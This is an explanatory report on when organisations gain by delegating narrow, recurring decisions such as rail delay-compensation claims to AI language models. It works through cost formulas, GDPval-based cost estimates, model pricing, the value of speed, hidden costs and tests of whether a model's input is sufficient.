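# When to Delegate Narrow Decisions to AI Systems for Speed and Cost

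## What is a narrow decision, and what does it mean to delegate one?

Much of a large organisation's work consists of small decisions that recur thousands of times. An insurer approves or refuses a claim, a bank releases or holds a payment, and a research team keeps or discards a paper after reading its summary. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now make many of these decisions in seconds and for a few cents each. Most recent systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to take in written material and produce a written answer. Whether an organisation gains by delegating a decision depends first on the kind of decision.

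A narrow decision is a repeated choice among a few fixed outcomes, made case by case using a standard that people can state. Management textbooks have an earlier, broader concept called the "programmed decision". LibreTexts' *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* uses the term for any recurring decision, even a fairly complex one, for which managers can develop guiding rules.

A hypothetical rail operator compensates passengers whose trains ran late. Each claim comes with a ticket and a journey date, and a clerk either pays or refuses it. Every mistake is therefore either a wrong payment or a wrong refusal, and the operator can count each kind. The claims are also independent. Paying one passenger doesn't change the next passenger's entitlement, so the operator can measure the error rate on a sample and expect roughly the same rate on similar claims. When a committee divides a fixed grant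 budget, its decisions are not independent, because each award leaves less for the other applicants.

The rail operator's standard is its compensation rules. A standard can be clearly stated and still require some interpretation. For example, clerks may have to judge whether a passenger could reasonably have caught another train, but two trained clerks with the same file will mostly agree, and a supervisor can say which one was wrong when they don't. An error rate has no clear meaning without that much agreement.

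A narrow decision also leaves the decider with no continuing duty. Once the clerk has paid or refused, the clerk's part is over, and an appeal opens a new case. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a drug still has to watch how the patient responds and adjust the dose.

### Clear cases and hard ones

Deciding whether an invoice is a duplicate is about as narrow as a decision can be, because the company has either already paid this supplier for these goods or it hasn't. The accounts clerk needs the payment ledger to answer, but only for facts, and doesn't have to reconsider any earlier payment.

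Screening abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers, is nearly as clean an example of a narrow decision. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decision-making, which the team found by screening titles and abstracts. They kept a paper if it studied people working with a language model or described a system whose output was for people to review, and they dropped papers on systems that bypass people altogether. Another researcher could apply the same standard. Some abstracts left the extent of human involvement unclear, so the team read those papers in full to avoid losing relevant work. The decision was still narrow in those cases, because a decision can be narrow even when the input lacks a fact needed to make it.

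A bail hearing has a similar outline. In its simplest form, the judge either releases each defendant until trial or keeps them in custody. The standard is hard to apply because the judge has to estimate the chance that the defendant will flee or commit a crime, and then decide how large a chance justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted. A statute can list the relevant factors without fixing their weights, so two careful judges can disagree without either having misread it. No one can check a decision to detain against what happens later, because a person in custody has no chance to flee. Statistical predictions may still help the judge. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, cite earlier research on bail to argue that machines may help even with tasks that nobody should automate.

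Hiring fails on more counts, even though a company may choose between "invite" and "reject" hundreds of times a month. Candidates compete for the same post, so the cases are not independent. Few managers could write down what they mean by a person who will suit the team, and the manager has to work with whoever gets the job. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a manager may also observe things about an applicant that the CV does not contain. They add that the manager may want to discriminate by race or gender, which is a drawback of human discretion.

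A narrow decision is often part of a wider one. An employer hiring a driver can separate out the narrow question of whether an applicant holds the legally required licence. Employers need to choose carefully what to separate. A minimum of ten years' experience is just as easy to state, but it screens applicants by how long they have done the job instead of how well they would do it.

### From Fitts's list to language models

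The study of which tasks to give to machines goes back to air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed people as better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and machines as better at quick and forceful responses, repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The group hedged its list because nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. It held that people remain necessary to the extent that the work can't be reduced to "logical, pre-set procedures". It left the economics aside, but noted that any real division of labour has to balance safety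 and efficiency against money.

Later researchers replaced the two columns with a scale. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints the ten-level version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries it out if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a claims system could look up a train's arrival time with no human help and still leave the decision to a clerk.

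For most of this history, a computer could apply a rule only to facts that someone had already entered in fixed fields. Cummings considered rule-based work a potentially good candidate for automation, but warned that the algorithms were brittle because they used only the quantifiable variables that designers had chosen in advance. The alternative was to train a statistical model on thousands of past decisions, which requires a good record of them and tends to reproduce their faults. A language model can take the compensation rules in plain English, together with a passenger's letter and a photograph of the ticket, and return an answer without any training on past claims. This makes it possible to delegate many more narrow decisions to machines. It also removes a safeguard, because a team that trained a model on past cases had answers to test it against, whereas an organisation can start using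 a language model without any measure of its accuracy.

### Delegation, assistance and selective automation

Delegation means letting the AI system's output take effect without a person deciding that case, whereas in assistance a person sees the output and still decides. The difference is in what happens when nobody acts. At level 5 of the ten-level scale, a claim stays unpaid until a clerk approves it, so the clerk is deciding. At level 6, the claim goes through unless a clerk stops it before the time runs out, so an office too busy to look has delegated the decision, even if its procedures call the arrangement something else. Levels 7 to 10 are all delegation and differ mainly in how much people find out afterwards.

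Selective automation means letting the AI system decide some cases and sending the rest to people. It has no single place on the scale because the level of automation changes from case to case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied a form in which a language model sorts the cases. The model predicts the answer in a case, such as whether a lender approved a loan application, and then, given that prediction, either implements it or escalates the case to a person. A fixed rule can sort the cases instead, for example by sending every claim above a certain sum to a clerk.

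Phrases such as "human in the loop" blur these differences. Lubars and Tan use the phrase for an arrangement in which the AI leads and asks a person for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate. If the person confirms every case, this is assistance, and the organisation still pays for a human decision each time. If the system asks about only some cases, it is selective automation, and most of the labour cost may disappear. Lubars and Tan also collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks, and the average response did not favour full automation for any of them. This result has little bearing on narrow decisions because each task drew four or five responses per version of the survey, respondents agreed with one another only weakly, and the tasks varied widely, with one being breaking up with a romantic partner.

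Assistance alone can take many forms. Chappidi and colleagues sorted the systems in their review into 17 recurring patterns of roles for people and models. When they tried different patterns on clinical diagnostic cases, the choice of pattern could change the model's output. So a hospital or an insurer that has tested a model only as an adviser doesn't yet know how it will perform when it makes the decision itself.

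Who has the final say also affects how hard people work. Athey and colleagues analyse an organisation that gives formal authority to either an employee or an AI system, while the other can still report its findings. The system identifies the best option for the organisation with probability E. The employee can put effort into learning about the options, and gains b if the employee's own favourite goes ahead, or a fraction β of b if the system's choice does.

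If the system has authority, the employee's knowledge matters only when the system has failed, so the employee gains (1 − E)b from becoming informed. If the employee has authority, the gain is (1 − Eβ)b, the full benefit minus what the system's recommendation would have brought anyway. Since β is at most 1, the employee works at least as hard when the employee has authority. Under both arrangements, effort falls as the system gets better. The formulas will not predict the effort of a claims clerk, who has little personal stake in how a claim turns out, but they give a reason to doubt any plan that relies on people staying as attentive beside a good system as they were without one.

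### Errors, ground truth and context

A decision with two outcomes can be wrong in two ways. If the rail operator treats payment as the positive outcome, a false positive is a payment to someone the rules do not entitle, at the operator's expense, and a false negative is the refusal of a valid claim, at the passenger's expense. A single error rate does not distinguish between them, so two systems can each be wrong in 5% of claims while one pays invalid claims and the other refuses valid ones. The loss per error, written L, is the average cost of a wrong decision to everyone it affects, taken across both kinds of error.

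Calling a decision wrong requires a ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the decisions. In the data of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the ground truth for a hotel booking is an event, whether the guest kept or cancelled it. For loans and online comments it is a human judgement: what the lender decided, or whether paid raters found the comment toxic. A model that matches 80% of the loan records has agreed with past lenders 80% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the lenders were right. An organisation that wants to improve on its past decisions therefore can't find out whether they were right by scoring a model against them.

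Selective automation often relies on the system's confidence, which is useful for sorting cases only if it is calibrated. When a calibrated system gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the confidence of eight language models from how often they escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested. Averages can hide miscalibration. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an average inferred confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its confidence was as much as 38 percentage points below its accuracy on loan applications and as much as 27 points above it on toxic comments.

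The context of a decision is all the facts, rules and background on which the right answer depends. The context window is the largest amount of text or other data that a model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and model providers usually charge by the token as well. A delay claim with its ticket and a few pages of rules comes to several thousand tokens, well within the window of a current model. But a large window does not ensure that the right facts are in it. If the operator's record of a cancelled train is in a database that isn't connected to the claims system, the record won't reach the model, however large the window is.

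### The rail operator's figures

The invented rail operator decides 100,000 delay-compensation claims a year. A clerk spends 10 minutes on each claim at $36 an hour, or $6 a claim, and gets 4% of claims wrong. The AI system costs $0.05 a claim and gets 5% wrong. A wrong decision costs the passenger and the operator a combined $40 on average. Delegation is worth it if the saving exceeds the cost of the extra errors and the checking.

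The price of $0.05 is realistic. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared the cost of using language models for the kinds of tasks that researchers pay online participants to do. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, a cheap Google model, averaged $0.03 a task with 78% accuracy, and the two most accurate models reached 82.5% for less than $0.25. Those accuracies are for different tasks, so they don't show how often a model would misjudge a rail claim. The 4% and the 5% are assumptions. With them, the machine is much cheaper but slightly worse, which makes the choice hard.

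## When do speed and cost favour the machine?

### The cost rule

A decision costs something to make, and it costs more if it turns out to be wrong. Let c be the cost of making one decision, e the error rate and L the loss per error, with H marking the human figures and A the AI system's. If people decide, the average total cost of a case is

c_H + e_H × L.

An organisation that delegates pays for the system, for any human checking that continues, and for the system's errors. With q for the cost of checking per decision, the total is

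c_A + q + e_A × L.

Delegation is worth it when its total is the lower one. Putting the costs of deciding on one side and the costs of error on the other gives the rule:

delegate if c_H − c_A − q > (e_A − e_H) × L.

If the system is more accurate than the people it replaces, the right side is negative, and the system is worth using even if it costs as much as they do.

Suppose for now that nobody checks the rail operator's system, so q is zero. Deciding a claim costs $7.60 with a clerk ($6 of working time plus 4% of $40) and $2.05 with the AI system (five cents plus 5% of $40). The difference of $5.55 comes to $555,000 over a year's 100,000 claims. The operator keeps the whole saving on labour, while passengers bear part of the cost of 1,000 additional wrong decisions.

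Some of these figures are guesses, so the operator needs to know how far off they can be before the answer changes. Solving the rule for the system's error rate gives a break-even point of e_H + (c_H − c_A − q) / L = 4% + $5.95 / $40, or about 18.9%. Solving it for the loss gives (c_H − c_A − q) / (e_A − e_H) = $5.95 / 0.01, or $595. The operator could also spend up to $5.55 a claim on checking, about nine minutes of a clerk's time, before the advantage disappeared.

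The break-even loss is the most useful of these because L is usually the hardest figure to estimate. The operator doesn't have to settle whether a wrong decision costs $40 or $70 if it is confident that the figure is well below $595. But the margin shrinks if the operator has underestimated both the loss and the system's error rate. If the system's error rate is three points above the clerks' instead of one, the break-even loss falls to $198. If a wrong decision costs $200, the clerks become the better choice once the system is wrong in more than 7% of claims. The margin in this example is wide because the stakes are small and labour is expensive, and it would be narrower for a decision with larger stakes.

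### What an average loss hides

An average of $40 can contain a few very costly errors. Suppose that 99 out of 100 wrong decisions cost $20 and the other costs $2,020, because a passenger with a large and valid claim takes the operator to court. The average is still $40. But the clerks and the system may not make the expensive mistake equally often, because a clerk may slow down when a claim looks unusual and the system may treat it like any other. If one in 15 of the system's errors were of the expensive kind, its error rate would still be 5%, but its average loss per error would be about $153 and its total cost about $7.72 a claim, slightly more than the clerk's.

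An ordinary trial could easily miss this. In 500 test claims the system would make about 25 errors, with an 18% chance that none of them was expensive. The operator therefore needs a separate loss for each side, and the comparison becomes c_A + q + e_A × L_A < c_H + e_H × L_H. The operator also has to look for expensive errors, for example by writing test claims that resemble past court cases.

Errors can also do more harm when they are all the same. Ten clerks who misread rules do so in different ways and on different days, but a system that misapplies one rule can refuse every claim of that type until somebody notices. A regulator may investigate 2,000 identical refusals when it would not investigate 2,000 scattered ones.

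### OpenAI's GDPval calculation

The saving is very different when a person reviews each output and redoes the bad ones. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculated this saving for OpenAI's models in October 2025. GDPval is a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The tasks are much larger than narrow decisions, typically producing a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, but the costs have the same structure.

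A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, which cost $361 at median wages for the occupation (H). Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86 (R). M is the model's own cost, and w is its success rate, the share of tasks on which the expert preferred the model's work.

The simplest comparison divides H by M. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, this gave an advantage of 90 times in speed and 474 times in cost. It assumes that every output is usable and that nobody needs to look at it. The team then considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

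M + R + (1 − w) × H.

GPT-5 cost about $0.76 a task and succeeded on 39% of them, so the sum is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Dividing $361 by that sum gives a cost advantage of 1.18. The same calculation in minutes gives a speed advantage of 1.12.

| Model | Success rate | Simple ratio, speed / cost | After review and redoing, speed / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
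| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 |

The simple ratio ranks the four models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o was the cheapest and fastest, but a professional who used it would have lost time and money.

Trying the model is worth it when M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives a break-even success rate of

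w = (M + R) / H,

which for GPT-5 is $86.76 / $361, or about 24%. In time it is higher, at about 28%, because review took up a larger share of the minutes than of the money. Nearly all of the threshold comes from the cost of review. If the model had been free, the break-even rate would have been 23.8%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the expected cost if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good. It is (M + R) / w, because a good attempt takes 1 / w tries on average. For GPT-5 this raised the cost advantage to 1.63. The break-even success rate is still 24%, and repeated attempts improve the ratio for models above that rate but worsen it for models below it, such as GPT-4o, whose ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

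The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. The team thought this underestimated the models, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But the formula also errs in the models' favour, because tasks differ and a model that has failed at one is more likely to fail at it again. The single-attempt estimate is probably too favourable as well. The models succeeded most often on tasks of under two hours, so failures were concentrated in the tasks that cost most to redo, but the published ratios come from multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost.

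The calculation left out the review that a professional's work often gets, and the possibility that the professional's work was also bad. It also left out catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. When the team asked other experts to rate GPT-5's failures, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 failed on 61% of tasks, this suggests that slightly under 2% of all its outputs were catastrophic. Using the outputs without review would save about $360 a task, but catastrophes would cancel that saving if they cost an average of $20,000 each.

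### Newer models and current prices

GPT-5's success rate is long out of date. The updated *GDPval* poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) put the best model at about 74%, counting ties with the professional as successes. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, also counting ties. Counting ties makes sense here because nobody needs to redo work as good as a professional's.

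The model's own cost has risen with longer reasoning. In February, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks. At $25 per million, the higher of the model's two prices, that is about $18 a task. With $18, 84.9% and the unchanged 2025 figures for people, the formula gives $18 + $86 + 0.151 × $361, or about $159. This makes the cost advantage about 2.3, compared with 1.18 for GPT-5.

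Review accounts for more than half of the $159. Even a free model that never failed would still need $86 of review, so its advantage would be only 4.2 ($361 divided by $86). Further gains in accuracy therefore bring less and less unless people also review less or faster. The maximum advantage can be much lower for narrow decisions. A professional can judge a finished slide deck in far less time than it takes to make one, but a clerk who checks a refusal properly has to read the same ticket and rules needed to decide the claim. When review costs as much as deciding, the break-even success rate is 100% and the machine saves nothing.

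The 84.9% is the latest figure that fits the formula. Since then, OpenAI has reported GDPval results as Elo ratings, calculated from head-to-head contests, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rating 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that it would beat GPT-5.5 in about four contests in five. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November. Because these contests are between models, they show that models have improved, but not how often their work matches a professional's. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, found that GPT-5.6's improvement over GPT-5.5 on GDPval varied across categories of work.

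Success rates also carry over badly from one set of tasks to another. The GDPval prompts supplied the full context of each task, and GPT-5 did worse when the team shortened them. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a harder test drawn from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, on which the best model scored 12%. The test deliberately leaves out government and insurance, where many narrow decisions are made, so a claims office can learn little from the 12%. It can't rely on the 84.9% either, so it has to measure the error rate on its own claims.

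Prices are easier to establish. A delay claim might take 6,000 tokens of input, including the rules and a picture of the ticket, and 500 tokens of output. *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists Anthropic's small model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80% in July, to $0.20 and $1.20. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives $4 and $20 for a much stronger model.

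| Model | Cost of a claim with 500 output tokens | Cost of a claim with 5,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0009 | $0.0031 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0018 | $0.0072 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.034 | $0.124 |

The right-hand column allows for a model that reasons at length before answering, because providers bill the reasoning as output. The amount of reasoning varies so much that listed prices can be a poor guide to the total cost. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, used two models to match audio recordings to printed text. Claude Opus 5 had the lower price per output token but cost between 21% and 80% more per unit of work, because it produced more tokens. An organisation should measure the cost by running a few hundred real cases.

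For the rail operator, the fall in prices barely affects whether to use the system. If the system's cost drops from five cents a claim to a tenth of a cent, the break-even error rate rises only from 18.9% to 19.0%, because that rate depends mainly on the clerk's $6 and the cost of errors. Low prices matter more in choosing a model. Moving from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 adds about 3.3 cents a claim, and with a loss of $40 per error, the stronger model pays for itself if it prevents one error in every 1,200 claims. Choosing the cheapest model to save a few thousand dollars a year would be a mistake if it is noticeably less accurate.

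The price of the model matters again when the work is long. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports an average cost of $5.98 per task on a set of difficult tests, with the model at its highest effort setting. At that price, the rail operator would save two cents a claim compared with the cost of labour. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most expensive model already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

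### What speed is worth

A faster decision is often cheaper because it uses less labour, and c_H already includes that labour. Counting the time saved again as "speed" would overstate the case for the machine. The rule still omits the cost that waiting imposes on the people affected. If d is the cost of a day's delay, and t_H and t_A are the days from a case's arrival to its decision, the left side of the rule gains the term d × (t_H − t_A). Both times include the queue, so t_H may be three weeks for a claim that takes a clerk ten minutes.

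A late decision on card fraud is almost worthless. A bank has to accept or decline a payment while the customer stands at the till, and once a thief has left with the goods, the bank can only try to recover the money. No clerk can review the case in that time, so the bank should compare the AI system with other options that are just as fast, such as accepting every payment or declining by a fixed rule, rather than with a clerk's error rate. Some transfers can wait an hour, which gives a person time to decide. For those, the bank should compare a slower human decision with a faster automatic one, with d as the cost of holding up honest customers.

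Waiting in a queue can also do serious harm. A family waiting for a decision on welfare benefits may have nothing to live on, and a patient's disease may progress before anyone reads the scan. In such cases d is large, but L is usually large too, because a wrong refusal also harms the person who is waiting. A wrong refusal, however fast, puts the applicant in the queue for appeals. If appeals take three months, a system that cuts the first wait from three weeks to a minute still leaves some applicants waiting much longer than they should, and their delay barely changes the average waiting time.

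An organisation can shorten a queue by delegating only some of its cases. In the simplest textbook model, with one clerk and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is the handling time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the clerk is busy. If a clerk takes ten minutes a case and is busy 99% of the time, the average wait is 990 minutes, or about two working days. Delegating one case in eleven would reduce the clerk's busy time to 90% and the average wait for the remaining cases to 90 minutes.

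Hiring would have the same effect. Ten per cent more clerk time costs the operator about $0.60 a claim, so it shouldn't credit the AI system with more than $0.60 for a reduction in waiting that extra staff could achieve. It should count the full value of speed only where people can't provide that speed at any reasonable price, such as an answer within seconds. If an immediate answer were worth $1 to each passenger, the break-even error rate would rise from 18.9% to 21.4%.

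Faster decisions have no value when the result isn't used until later. If the operator pays all compensation on the last day of the month, a passenger whose claim the system approves on the 3rd gets the money no sooner than one whose claim a clerk approves on the 20th. Such an operator can save money by accepting slower answers. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate to customers who could wait for a batch of results and at 2.5 times the standard rate to those who wanted priority. At GPT-5.5's launch prices, processing 100,000 delay claims would cost about $2,250 in batches and $11,250 with priority, though passengers would be paid on the same date either way.

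### Costs that estimates leave out

The system's price per claim doesn't include integration. Somebody has to link the system to the ticket database and the payment system, write and test the instructions, and repeat part of this whenever the rules or the model change. These costs are mostly fixed, so whether they matter depends on volume. If integration costs $300,000 and lasts three years, it adds $1 a claim for an operator with 100,000 claims a year. For an operator with 5,000, it adds $20 a claim, and using clerks is much cheaper.

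The saving on labour may also be smaller than it looks. The operator saves $6 a claim only if it pays for fewer hours or gives the clerks other work worth as much. If it lays clerks off, redundancy payments reduce the saving.

The calculation should include appeals and complaints even when the original decision was right. Passengers who learn that a machine refused them may be more likely to ask for a person. Suppose the operator refuses 30% of claims, and the share of refusals that lead to an appeal rises from 5% to 15%. If an appeal takes a clerk 20 minutes, the increase adds an average of $0.36 to the cost of each claim. The operator can afford that here, but it is nearly as much as the $0.40 that the system's extra errors cost. Complaints are easy to overlook because a different department often answers them. L may already include the cost of an appeal that corrects an error, and the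 operator should count it only once.

Faster, cheaper decisions also attract more cases. Passengers who would never have filled in a form and waited three weeks may claim if the answer comes in a minute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made a broader version of this point in September. According to ASCII.jp's *AIは仕事を奪うどころか“新しい仕事を増やす”* (2026), OpenAI expects lower costs to create work that was previously not worth doing. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that prediction, but its own usage data are at least consistent with it. The average business user sent 1.4 times as many requests in late November as in late April. OpenAI also released new models in those months, so the growth can't be attributed to price alone.

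Each additional claim costs the rail operator and its passengers $2.05 and saves nothing in clerks' wages, so it is worthwhile only if deciding it has some value. Paying a passenger who was always entitled to compensation has value, although it will strain the operator's budget. Deciding a surge of speculative claims would add no value, and the surge would also change the mix of cases, so an error rate measured on last year's claims might no longer apply. Volume would have to reach about 3.7 times its old level before the total cost matched what the clerks used to cost, so growth alone is unlikely to reverse the decision, though it can easily make a staffing plan unworkable.

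Commonwealth Bank of Australia had this problem in 2025, with customer calls instead of claims. In July it announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot", which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank then had to concede that calls were rising, with managers using overtime and team leaders answering phones. On August 21 the bank reversed the cuts. Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error* quotes its statement that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologised to the staff, who could keep their jobs or take voluntary redundancy.

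The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot caused it, or that the bot answered badly. The bank's mistake was to treat a fall in calls as a lasting saving. Even the claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week looks small beside the cuts. Spread over 45 people, it is about nine calls each per working day, which would fill the day only if the calls were very long. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the union had also campaigned against the cuts for weeks, so the bank may not have reversed them because of call volumes alone.

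ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* concludes that companies should wait a few months before starting redundancies. For the rail operator, keeping every clerk for three months while it counts claims, appeals and complaints would cost $150,000, about a quarter of the expected first-year saving. The operator would then still have trained clerks if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

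## How can one tell whether everything the decision needs is in the model's input?

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in the data behind it, so its prediction stays at 90%, and refining it with data from a thousand ordinary evenings would not fix this.

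An AI system can wrongly decide a claim when the case depends on a fact outside its input. A rail operator can pay three cents more per claim for a stronger model, but that model will still refuse a passenger whose entitlement depends on something nobody wrote down. An input is sufficient if it contains everything needed to decide the case as well as a well-informed person would. An overall error rate of 5% doesn't show how many of the errors come from insufficient input, and the operator can't choose a remedy without knowing that.

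Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes it from implicit knowledge, which someone could in principle work out from other records. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room with readings from the whole site. The room gave the company less control than expected. Experienced operators had been noticing trouble early as they walked through the plant, from a new smell or a change in a machine's sound, and no instrument sent those signals to the control room.

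A language model can recover some tacit knowledge if it has records of how experts applied it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, records of maths tutoring in which a novice and an expert each responded to a pupil's mistake. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People with no maths tutoring experience then used different sets of guidance to respond to pupils' mistakes, with 85 to 99 people per condition. Those given the model's steps scored closer to the experts than those given the steps that expert teachers had described in interviews.

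The experts in that study were reacting to a conversation that the model could read in full. A model might likewise learn a claims clerk's sense of which excuses are genuine from a record of the letters and the clerk's decisions. It couldn't learn to recognize a failing pump by its smell, because the smell was never recorded.

### Four conditions

The input is sufficient only if somebody has recorded the facts, the system can access the record, the record fits in the context window, and the model uses it. Any of these conditions can fail in a delay claim, and the remedies are very different.

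| Condition | How a delay claim can fail it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has recorded the fact | Station staff told passengers to wait for a later train and made no note | Have staff write it down, or ask the passenger |
| The system can reach the record | The cancellation is in a database that isn't connected to the claims system | Connect the database |
| The record fits in the context window | The claim comes with years of correspondence | Select the relevant part |
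| The model uses the record | The cancellation notice is in the middle of a long file and the model overlooks it | Shorten the file or change the model |

Buying a better model helps with the last row and sometimes the third.

The information a decision needs is often hard to gather because organisations keep their rules, as well as their facts, in many different places. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, give the example of an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. The AI system has to post it, send it to a procurement specialist or send it for compliance review. A process diagram requires every mismatch to be clarified. A written procedure accepts price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but a separate policy sends any difference on medical equipment to compliance, whatever the amount. The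 supplier's risk class is stored in another system, and a help article explains who is responsible at one subsidiary.

A system given the procedure but not the policy would post a €200 difference on surgical instruments and could quote the rule that allowed it. The team, which works for the process software company SAP Signavio, proposes a shared store in which each entry holds one rule, when it applies and its source. An organisation delegating one narrow decision may only need to keep the relevant rules in one up-to-date document.

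Without running the model, the operator can check whether the AI system has access to the information clerks use. It takes 50 recent claims, asks the clerks who decided them to list every screen, document and colleague they consulted, and tries to fetch each item through the AI system's account. Clerks will list colleagues more often than managers expect. Information can also arrive too late. If the train database updates overnight, a claim filed on the evening of a delay reaches the model before the record of the delay does.

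### An outsider with the model's input

The most direct way to test whether the input is sufficient is to have an outsider decide claims using only what the model gets. The outsider should know how to assess claims but never have worked in the office that handles them. An insider decides the same claims with the usual access to databases, colleagues and memory. If the outsider does as well as the insider, the input is probably sufficient. If the model then does worse than the outsider, the problem is how the model uses the input.

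Suppose the operator runs this test on 500 claims. At 10 minutes a claim for each person, it costs about $6,000 in working time. The two people disagree on 25 claims. Some of these disagreements arise because people read a rule differently, and a second outsider would disagree with the first almost as often. So the operator should ask the insider what settled each of the 25. If the answer for five of them is a fact outside the input, about 1% of claims depend on information the model isn't given. Before deciding each claim, the outsider should also write down anything a careful person would want to find out first. These notes are often more useful than the count because they identify the missing information.

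Even a sample of 500 claims can miss a rare fact. If one kind of missing fact affects one claim in 200, there is an 8% chance that none of the 500 contains it, and with 100 claims the chance is 61%. The test also can't find facts the insider doesn't know. An insider who has never heard of a side agreement with a bus company will agree with the outsider, and both will be wrong.

### Taking parts of the input away

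Another approach is to remove part of the input and measure how much worse the decisions become. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. They shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse with the shorter prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the context for itself.

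The rewritten prompts left out directions to the data more than the data itself, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can fail to find a fact it can access. The experiment also removed several kinds of guidance together, so we can't tell which kind mattered. An organisation that wants to know what to supply should remove one item at a time.

The rail operator could test the system on 1,000 claims with known correct answers, and might find that the error rate rises from 5% to 8% without the records of missed connections. If each error costs $40, those records save $1.20 a claim, which the operator can compare with the cost of supplying them. If the error rate stays at 5% without the photograph of the ticket, either the booking record already contains the same information or the model ignores the photograph. The operator can find out which by replacing the photograph with one of a ticket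 for the wrong date, since a model that uses the photograph should detect the conflict.

Removing items from the input measures only the value of what is already there. To look for missing items, the operator has to add things that clerks consult and the model lacks, such as the helpline's log, until the error rate stops falling. GDPval gives no guidance on this. It excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people, so somebody had already gathered the context for the tasks that remained.

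### Do people's decisions contain information that the input lacks?

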